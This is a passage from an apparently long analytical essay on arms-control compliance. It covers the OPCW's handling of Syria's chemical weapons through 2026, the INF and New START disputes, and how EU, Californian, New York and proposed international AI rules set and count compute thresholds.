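Russia also attacked the investigators' methods, which were open to challenge because there was no agreed standard of proof. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) notes that Russia questioned investigators' procedures whenever it disliked the result, and never supplied physical evidence for its own claims. It refers to posts from 2018 on Russia's response to the Salisbury poisoning.

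The majority did not give the OPCW a general power to identify attackers. Arias told the Conference in 2025 that such a power "was out of the question" in 2018 (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties*, 2025). Member states would have to decide case by case whether to set up a similar team for another country. Until then, the Secretariat could only help with a national investigation if the country asked.

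### Ninety days

The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on 24 and 30 March, and chlorine on the town's hospital on 25 March. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court would require. The sarin findings also implied a second violation, because Syria's declared stockpile was gone before the attacks. Syria had either hidden some sarin or, as Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out, made more.

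On 9 July 2020 the Council asked Syria to do three things within 90 days:

1. declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah;
2. declare all the chemical weapons and related facilities it still had;
3. resolve every outstanding issue with its original declaration.

The Council adopted the decision by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against. The decision needed 28 votes in favour, only one fewer than it received.

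Russia and other opponents also complained that such votes were destroying the OPCW's practice of deciding by consensus. The practice had value because the organisation relies on governments to declare facilities and admit inspectors. But requiring consensus would have let any one of Syria's supporters on the Council block the demand.

Syria completed none of the three measures in time. This met Article XII's condition that a member must first have failed to fulfil a request, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend several of Syria's rights. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office in either body. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it kept all its obligations. According to Newsday, no member had been sanctioned this way before. Syria would get its rights back once the Director-General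 reported that it had completed all three measures.

The sanction did not bring the Assad government into compliance. Losing its vote at the OPCW was a light punishment for a government that was already fighting a civil war and still had Russia's support.

### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Two months later Arias met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, published by a Syrian human rights group, reports that the new authorities accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including that of the investigators. Syria remained bound by its obligations because a change of government does not cancel a state's treaty commitments.

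Syria had declared 26 locations, and the Secretariat had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and received dozens of boxes of documents. They found a chemical warfare agent in decaying, buried barrels. Some evidence was lost despite Syria's cooperation: 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

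In May the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's representative at the OPCW, Mohammad Katoub, told Reuters that they had found more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin, according to Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. These finds strongly support the Secretariat's long-standing view that Assad's declaration was incomplete.

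Syria amended its declaration on 15 June. It has since declared another production facility, a newly discovered nerve-agent ingredient, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to a UN briefing reported by ThePrint. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told the Conference in November that this was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Earlier in November, a team had identified more equipment that it believed was connected with making or using chemical weapons.

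Syria's new government cooperated but still could not meet the terms set for its predecessor, and the Council had to decide how to treat it. In October 2025 the Council allowed faster on-site destruction in exceptional cases, and encouraged the Conference to reconsider the suspension of Syria's rights if progress continued. That November the Conference authorized the Council to restore those rights "taking into account any progress made", according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The Conference added that this set no precedent.

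On 9 July 2026, six years to the day after its 90-day demand, the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar drafted the decision, and 66 other states co-sponsored it. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026) describes this as a record. Nineteen of the 26 declaration issues were still open, so Syria had not met the condition set in 2021. The same day, the Council approved plans for verifying Syria's storage sites and the destruction of empty munitions.

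This was reasonable, since the new government had to find the weapons before it could declare them, and the people who hid them had strong reasons not to help. It also brought Syria's treatment closer to the 2011 arrangement of plans, regular reports and inspections. The drawback is that the next government to lose its rights may expect to regain them for good behaviour, despite what the Conference wrote about precedent.

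### What voting gained and cost

The OPCW's members voted to record a finding that Syria and its allies opposed, and to attach a penalty to it. Syria denied the attacks but could not block the Council from rejecting its denial. A commission that acts only by consensus could not have recorded the finding or imposed the penalty.

The votes did not get rid of any weapons while Assad was in power. Syria's declared chemicals left the country in 2014 under a plan that Washington and Moscow had agreed in 2013, and the next verified destruction came only when a new government wanted it. The plan also had a serious flaw, because Syria kept part of its arsenal. The Secretariat noticed this because its own staff compared Syria's declaration with samples and documents for more than a decade. That work probably mattered more than the suspension once inspectors gained access.

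Voting also made the OPCW more divided. Members that lost the votes could dismiss the investigators as illegitimate, and the majority accepted a mandate that covered only Syria. So when three African states raised alleged chemical attacks in Sudan in 2025, the OPCW had no standing team that could name those responsible.

Iran wanted a finding against the United States in 2011, and a majority could in theory have adopted one. It would have added little, because the United States already admitted that it was late. Syria's government denied the central facts, so an official finding mattered much more there, even though inspectors found the bombs only after the government changed.

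## The INF and New START commissions, 2013–2026

The OPCW's members could outvote Syria and put a finding on record. But when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the INF Treaty, the only compliance body available was a commission in which Russia had a veto. The commission had not met for more than a decade. It met twice about the accusation without result, and the treaty ended in 2019. New START's commission apparently never met again after Russia called off a session in November 2022, the day before it was due to open.

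### How the INF Treaty measured range

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warheads they carried, and never to build or flight-test new ones. It did not limit missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspections continued until May 2001, after which each side could monitor the other only by national technical means.

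The treaty measured range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) explains. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts along a predictable arc, so its range was the longest distance it had flown in tests. A cruise missile can turn in flight, so its range was the distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion". A cruise missile could therefore be illegal even if it had never flown 500 kilometres. To establish a violation, an observer would need to estimate the missile's weight and fuel as well as watch it fly, and a single test would rarely be enough.

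Ship-launched missiles were legal, so the treaty let the parties test them on land from a fixed launcher used only for testing. It also classified missiles and launchers by type. If one missile had a prohibited range, the treaty treated every missile of that type as having it, and once a launcher had fired a prohibited missile, every launcher of that type was illegal.

Suppose engineers fire a missile 2,000 kilometres from a fixed stand, as they might to test a missile designed for launch from ships, and later fire a missile 400 kilometres from a truck. Each flight looks legal by itself. But if the two missiles are the same type, the truck-launched missile also has a range of 2,000 kilometres, so it and every truck like the one that launched it are illegal. Proving the violation therefore depends on proving that the missiles are the same type.

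### The charge against the 9M729

Daniel Coats, then US director of national intelligence, described almost exactly this sequence in November 2018. According to his office's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first flew the 9M729 cruise missile "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Coats said Russia had tested it at the same site as legal missiles, probably to hide it among them.

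The tests had begun in 2008. The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013, briefed NATO in January 2014 and published the charge that July. Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet at first to protect New START, which the Senate was considering in 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, by then an under secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that officials had not known until later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. Her account is plausible, because flights from a fixed launcher would have looked like ordinary naval tests. But it does not explain why, after telling Congress, the administration waited well over a year to raise the matter with Russia.

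Russia denied having such a missile until the United States published its name in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was legal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

### Evidence that Russia could not see

According to TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018), Ryabkov also said that a serious inquiry required the Americans to name the missile, identify the test launches that broke the treaty, and supply the data showing that the missile had flown too far.

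The United States had done part of this. By 2017 the State Department said it had given Russia the internal name of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Podvig and Woolf think Russia could almost certainly identify the missile, but they criticise the Americans for raising the issue in a "piecemeal and opaque" way. They also think the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles in the two sets of tests were identical. It showed evidence to some NATO allies but never gave it to Russia or the public.

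Coats's office suspected that Russia wanted more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. The Insider reports that American officials never disclosed their collection methods, although their statements pointed to satellite imagery and intercepted telemetry, among other sources. The most important fact was probably also the hardest to reveal, because a photograph can show a launcher, but proving that two missiles are the same inside may require engineering data or an informant. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that the violation's complexity helps explain why the Obama administration had not released a "smoking gun".

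The United States persuaded selected governments by showing them secret evidence. The Dutch government said its own intelligence had confirmed the violation, according to VOA. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general still called a Russian breach only the "most plausible assessment", but in December the alliance's foreign ministers stated it as a fact. None of this helped in the commission, because any finding there needed the agreement of Russia, the government the Americans most wanted to keep the evidence from.

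A more limited disclosure might have been possible. In January 2019 a Russian general said that every surface-to-surface missile test at the site between 2008 and 2014, apart from those of intercontinental missiles, had stayed below the treaty's limit. *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (Podvig, 2019) argued that the United States should say whether this was false. An answer would have revealed little about how the United States knew, especially as Coats had already described the long flights in public. It would at least have turned a general denial into a disagreement about particular launches.

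Later evidence supports the American charge. A military source told Reuters that a 9M729 fired at Ukraine in October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) describes photographs of fragments marked 9M729 from a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, found the parts consistent with that missile. If Russia fired it from its own territory, the location of the wreckage alone shows that its range exceeds 500 kilometres. The Russian account now looks very weak, although this evidence does not quite prove what the missile could do in 2014, because Russia could have improved it after the treaty ended.

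### Two sessions in Geneva

Either party could call a meeting of the INF treaty's Special Verification Commission, and the other had to attend. The United States did not call one until October 2016, more than three years after it first raised the missile with Russia. The Congressional Research Service says the commission had last met in 2000, while *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) puts the last meeting 13 years before the new one, in about 2003.

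Officials had used ordinary diplomacy in the meantime. A former State Department official writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) of raising the missile with Russian counterparts more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016 without getting them to acknowledge that it existed.

The commission met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also attended, according to the US State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016). The governments released no account of their discussions. The following month Russia deployed the missile, according to later press reports. A second session in December 2017 also ended without an agreement.

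Podvig and Woolf believe that keeping the dispute outside the commission for so long hindered constructive discussion. An earlier session would probably not have made Russia more candid, given how it responded elsewhere. But in 2013 Russia was still testing the missile, and cancelling a test programme is easier than dismantling deployed battalions. A negotiated retreat would also have been easier if the Americans had asked for less at the start. Podvig and Woolf report that the Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation before the two sides discussed how to correct it. In the 1970s both governments had changed their conduct without admitting anything.

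### Russia's counter-charges

Russia accused the United States of breaking the same treaty with three programmes. It had complained about two of them, the target missiles and the drones, as early as 2000 or 2001, so it did not invent those complaints in response to the American charge.

| American system | Russian argument | American answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target missiles for missile defence tests | They use motors from old long-range missiles and fly to prohibited ranges, such as about 1,000 kilometres for the Hera | The treaty covered only missiles tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and allowed old booster stages in research |
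| Armed drones | They fit the definition of a cruise missile, an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift | A drone returns to base and flies again, so it is an aircraft that carries weapons |
| Mk-41 launchers at a missile defence site in Romania | Ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same launcher | The version on land lacks the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks |

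The 1987 negotiators had not foreseen armed drones, but a working commission could have dealt with them in an agreed statement. The Mk-41 launcher was a more serious problem. The Congressional Research Service calls the treaty's definitions "somewhat circular", because a missile was ground-launched if it came from a ground launcher, and the treaty covered a launcher if it fired ground-launched missiles. The United States took this to mean that a launcher that had only ever fired cruise missiles from ships was legal on land, regardless of what it could do there.

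Both governments changed their standard to suit the case. Russia defended the 9M729 by saying it had never been tested beyond the treaty's range limit, but objected to what the Mk-41 launcher could do. The United States judged the missile by its capability and the launcher by its history. The treaty text mostly supported the American position, since it defined a cruise missile's range by capability and a launcher by what it had launched. This did little to reassure Russia, which had no way to check the launcher software in Romania.

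The US Army has since put a variant of the Mk-41 in its Typhon ground launcher, which can fire Tomahawks, as Liang (2025) reports in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. Typhon shows that adapting the Mk-41 to fire Tomahawks from land was practical, as Russia had feared. It does not show that the Romanian site could have fired them, because Typhon has its own supporting equipment.

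### The end of the INF Treaty

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. In December Russia said it would not let the United States inspect the 9M729 missile, according to Reuters' *Russia will not let US see missile at heart of nuclear dispute* (2018). But on 15 January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and show that it could not reach a prohibited range, if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure.

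A week later Russia showed journalists and foreign officers the missile's canister. It said that the 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer than a legal predecessor because of a larger warhead and new guidance system, and that its range was ten kilometres shorter. American and NATO officials stayed away. They had some justification, because observers cannot judge a missile's range from a closed canister. Even a demonstration flight would have proved little, since a crew can shorten a cruise missile's flight by loading less fuel. But inspectors could have measured the fuel tank, and the START commission had settled its dispute over warhead covers with similar joint measurements. The parties never tried to turn Russia's offer into joint measurements of this kind.

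The White House said that nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings had failed. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Russia promised not to deploy missiles the treaty had banned in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO dismissed the promise because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia dropped the promise in August 2025.

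### New START's converted launchers

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission worked much like the START commission.

Russia's main complaint was about how the United States had met its limits. The United States announced that it had met them in August 2017, and Russia did so in February 2018. According to SIPRI, each had raised questions about the other's implementation. The United States had removed 56 submarine missile tubes and 41 B-52 bombers from the count by converting them, rather than scrapping them, so that, it said, they could no longer launch nuclear weapons. Russia said it could not confirm this because the changes looked reversible. The United States was declaring exactly 800 launchers and bombers at the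 time, which was the treaty limit, so counting the 97 converted ones would have brought the total to 897.

This resembled the dispute over B-1 bombers that was unresolved when START expired, but it did not end New START. Inspections continued, and in 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed.

### The session in Cairo

Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The commission met in October 2021. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its cooperation with inspections, according to PBS's *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks*. Russia complained that its inspectors did not have equal access to American sites. This problem was suitable for the commission, which planned to meet in Cairo from 29 November to 6 December to discuss how to restart inspections.

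On 28 November Russia told the United States that it would "unilaterally postpone" the session, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* (2022). Moscow had made the decision "at the political level". It later refused to set a new date because of American words and actions over Ukraine. New START's protocol required a session within 45 days of the date requested, but the treaty set no penalty for missing that deadline and gave the United States no other body to appeal to.

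On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance with New START and found that Russia was violating the treaty by blocking inspections and refusing to meet. Wasil and colleagues call this the first formal American accusation of a Russian violation since the treaty took effect. Three weeks later President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could still send inspectors to check.

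New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its commission lapsed with it. The two governments had no replacement ready. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer included neither inspections nor a commission. Trump said he preferred to negotiate a better treaty.

### Political will and agreed facts

The RS-24 case fits Podvig and Woolf's emphasis on political will, because both governments understood what the missile was and neither wanted a quarrel. Podvig and Woolf also want a commission to focus on establishing facts that both sides accept. In the 9M729 dispute, the two governments agreed on very few facts, and neither was willing to concede much to save the treaty.

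For the INF Treaty, there is evidence from before the dispute that political will was missing. This matters because inferring a lack of will from every failure would make the theory impossible to refute. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, a senior Russian official, told US Defense Secretary Robert Gates that Russia wanted to withdraw so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia also proposed opening the treaty to other countries with such missiles, but none joined.

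New START shows that a dispute can continue even when both sides agree on the facts. Nobody disputed that inspections had stopped or that the Cairo session had not taken place. The Krasnoyarsk dispute was similar in its early years, when the radar's location was clear but the Soviets still would not change their position. Agreed facts seem to help mostly by making a settlement easier once both governments want one.

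### Management and enforcement

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, legal scholars who had served in the US government, were more optimistic. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, limited capacity to carry out a treaty, or the time it takes to make the required changes. They considered sanctions costly and rarely effective, and recommended managing compliance through better information, consultation and practical help.

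Many of the cases since 1972 support them. The disputes over the SA-5 radar and low concentration limits for chemicals were about wording, and those over drones and the Mk-41 were also partly about poor definitions. The Soviets were late in dismantling old launchers in 1976, and American and Russian destruction plants ran years behind schedule. More supervision and more time solved these problems.

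The 9M729 does not fit Chayes and Chayes's account well. If Coats was right, Russia understood the exemption for naval tests and built its programme around it, which takes both skill and a clear reading of the text. The halt to New START inspections began with the pandemic, a real practical obstacle, but by late 2022 Russia was giving political reasons. Chayes and Chayes claimed only that deliberate violations are uncommon, so two cases do not refute them. But counting cases gives a badly loaded aircraft the same weight as an illegal missile force, and the rare deliberate violations did most of the damage to treaties.

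George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that governments often comply because treaties ask them to do little that they would not have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves governments from what they would otherwise do. A deeper treaty gives each side more to gain from cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. In a simple form, cheating does not pay if

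gain from cheating < chance of detection × cost of the response.

If a violation is worth 10 units to a government and the other side has an even chance of detecting it, the response must harm that government by more than 20 units to deter the violation.

Podvig and Woolf note that several nuclear treaties merely confirmed forces the parties already planned, which partly supports this view. New START also fits, because after the suspension both governments promised to keep the limits, which evidently constrained them little, while Russia stopped the inspections and meetings it found burdensome.

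The INF Treaty and the first START are harder for the theory to explain, because both required large cuts and the two governments made them. Downs and colleagues could answer that these treaties also had the most intrusive inspections. Podvig and Woolf add that relations had improved before the governments signed either treaty, so the cuts may have been easier to make than their size suggests.

A treaty's depth can also change after signature. The INF ban became a greater disadvantage to Russia as countries near its borders acquired the missiles it had given up. Inspections ended in 2001, which probably reduced the chance of detection. The enforcement theory predicts cheating in this period, which is consistent with Coats's dating of the start of the 9M729 programme to the mid-2000s.

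The theory is less helpful about what the United States should have done after detecting the missile. Gottemoeller told Congress in December 2015 that exposure had restrained Russia, which had not yet deployed the missile, but Russia deployed it a year later. In the end the United States left the treaty, which freed Russia from a ban it had wanted to escape. Gorbachev had given up the Krasnoyarsk radar because he wanted START and the Americans could withhold it. By 2019 the United States had little comparable to offer or withhold.

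## Where AI rules draw the line, 2023–2026

Governments have been putting compute thresholds into their own AI rules since 2023. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted thresholds. Developers whose models exceed them must, for example, test the models or publish safety plans, but they may still train models of any size.

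Proposals for international agreements generally set much lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and disagreement about whether to count only the first large training run or also post-training and inference. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and would prohibit anyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues preferred to prohibit development that poses an "unacceptable risk" rather than set a number, so the limit would depend almost entirely on whoever judges the risk.

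### The presumption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The main legal test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

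The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these obligations, which it also enforces. A developer has to estimate its compute before the large training run begins. Once it knows that the model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving a figure in FLOP and explaining how it was calculated.

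The developer can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification, for example by submitting actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model will not be among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Having safeguards does not exempt it from the duties, because the Commission considers that a well-guarded model still poses the risk that the safeguards are there to control. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end that day, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

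The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel set up under the Act. The developer must comply as soon as it learns of the decision and must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission can adjust the threshold through secondary legislation.

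The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold mostly determines who has to make the case. A developer whose model is above it must argue for an exemption, while the European Commission must justify designating a model below it. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union gives the final interpretation of the Act.

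### What counts towards 10²⁵

The European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It considered an exhaustive list unfeasible because methods change so quickly, so it gave examples:

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The first large training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including samples that the developer discards | Yes |
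| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn from them | No |

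The rule on distillation can decide whether a model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²² FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The large model has 500 billion parameters and generates 100 billion tokens of training text. At about two operations per parameter for each token, generating the text takes about 10²³ FLOP. This brings the small model's total to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a sixtieth of the threshold. If the large model's training also counted, the total would be about five times the threshold.

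If the training text is publicly accessible, the Commission also excludes the compute used to generate it, and the total falls to 5 × 10²². Its reason is that synthetic text on the internet may be indistinguishable from other text. This is fair to a developer who downloads text written by somebody else's model. The exclusion is harder to defend when a developer publishes its own synthetic text to lower its count, but the guidelines treat both cases the same way.

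Developers can estimate compute from their hardware or from the size of the model and its training data. The hardware formula is

training compute = number of chips × time × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved.

The estimate has to be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. But the Commission stated its margin of error in advance, which the negotiators of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did not do.

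Scaffolding doesn't add to the count, which covers work to improve the model "prior to deployment". But it can affect whether a developer gets an exemption, because the Commission advises applicants to describe how they expect the model to use tools. It could also be a reason to designate a model that falls below the threshold, since designation depends on capabilities or impact.

### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

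The Commission treats all of the original developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, so the compute used for that work is added to the model's total. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough criterion for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

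If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the line for a company that fine-tunes it is a third of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that uses 9 × 10²⁴ stays below the line, while one that uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ becomes a provider and has to notify the Commission, which will presume that the new model also poses systemic risk. The Commission set the line as a fraction of the original compute because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes proportionally more compute. It concedes that few modifications are this large at present.

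SALT II's five per cent rule also compared a new system with an old one, but the Commission provided for cases where the old figure is unavailable. If a company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute, its limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 1.7 × 10²⁶, fifty times as much, so modifiers have a good reason to find out the original figure.

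The one-third criterion is less effective against repeated changes. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30 per cent of the original training compute, and none would become a provider, although together they would have added 90 per cent. The size of a modification also does not show its purpose, and a small amount of fine-tuning on dangerous material might matter far more than a large amount on legal contracts. However, the one-third figure is only "indicative", so the Commission can still find that a smaller modification made a significant change.

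### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a simpler rule. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The definition contains no rebuttable presumption, so a model above the threshold is a frontier model whether or not it is dangerous.

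The law seems to exempt most companies that fine-tune other people's models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that adds 10²⁴ operations to a model someone else trained with 2 × 10²⁶ has not itself used enough compute to meet it. But the wording is not entirely clear, because the model's total compute includes the original run.

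California requires developers to publish a new transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" frontier model. The largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also explain in a public safety framework how they decide when a modification is substantial. This leaves much of the discretion to the companies being regulated. They may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, but a company that sets a loose standard and follows it would be hard to fault.

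The law's definitions do not mention distillation or the cost of generating training data. They address scaffolding indirectly, through the definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. An agent that breaks into a power company's network may need a model, a web browser and hacking tools, and someone would have to decide how much the model contributed.

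New York law briefly covered distilled models. According to a client alert on JD Supra, the original RAISE Act applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute to train, and to models distilled from them if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The Act counted a smaller model as distilled only if it had "similar capabilities" to the larger one.

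Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the changes removed the cost threshold and the distillation rule. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the distillation rule never took effect. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has the same threshold and counting rule as California's law.

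The two states now share a definition, which makes compliance easier for developers. They also avoided arguments about how closely a small model's capabilities must match a frontier model's, and on which tests. But a cheap model with much of a frontier model's skill now falls outside the definition in both states. California's lawmakers partly acknowledged this problem in their findings, writing that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may require another law.

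Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of them law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Officials would need to measure capability to apply such a limit, and a FLOP count does this only indirectly.

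### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and their draft agreement is much stricter than any of these laws. It has three thresholds. The last column of this table gives the time that 16 H100s, a widely used type of AI chip, would need to reach each one:

| Threshold | What the draft requires above it | Time on 16 H100s |
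|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Prohibition | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition | 2 years |

These times assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their top speed. At top speed, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so 16 of them at half speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, 10²² operations take about 630,000 seconds, or just over a week.

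The largest cluster that the draft would allow outside monitored facilities is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The authors chose this size partly because such a cluster would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is impractically long. But it would take only about ten weeks to reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for post-training, so a group with $500,000 could download an existing model and exceed that limit on unmonitored chips. The authors say the cluster limit might have to come down to eight chips, which would lengthen the ten weeks to about 21. They also expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find, so a lower limit would be harder to enforce.

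The draft limits post-training separately because, by the paper's count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for anyone to download, and those copies cannot be recalled. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model older than the agreement as post-training.

This also settles the case of a developer who trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²³. The fine-tuning is illegal by itself, so nobody has to decide whether the two runs count as one. A developer could instead split the fine-tuning into three runs of 7 × 10²² FLOP, each below the limit, and the draft has no rule for adding them together. But each run would still need the inspectors' approval, because it would exceed the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP.

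### Counting operations and approving techniques

AI chips work faster when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. The draft counts the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore doesn't lower the count, while using numbers longer than 16 bits raises it. The EU counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

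Under MIRI's draft, training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list maintained by the agreement's technical staff, while smaller runs would not need this approval. A new training technique would be forbidden until the staff approved it, whereas the chemical weapons schedules leave out a new nerve agent until the parties add it. The list is the draft's main means of controlling distillation. The draft has no rule for counting the parent model's compute, but the staff could leave distillation off the list or approve only certain forms of it.

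The list would give the staff a great deal of power over ordinary research. Even a harmless improvement would need approval before anyone could use it in a run of moderate size. This is partly intentional, because the proposal is meant to stop most progress in training methods. A government that only wanted to slow the largest projects would probably find the list too broad.

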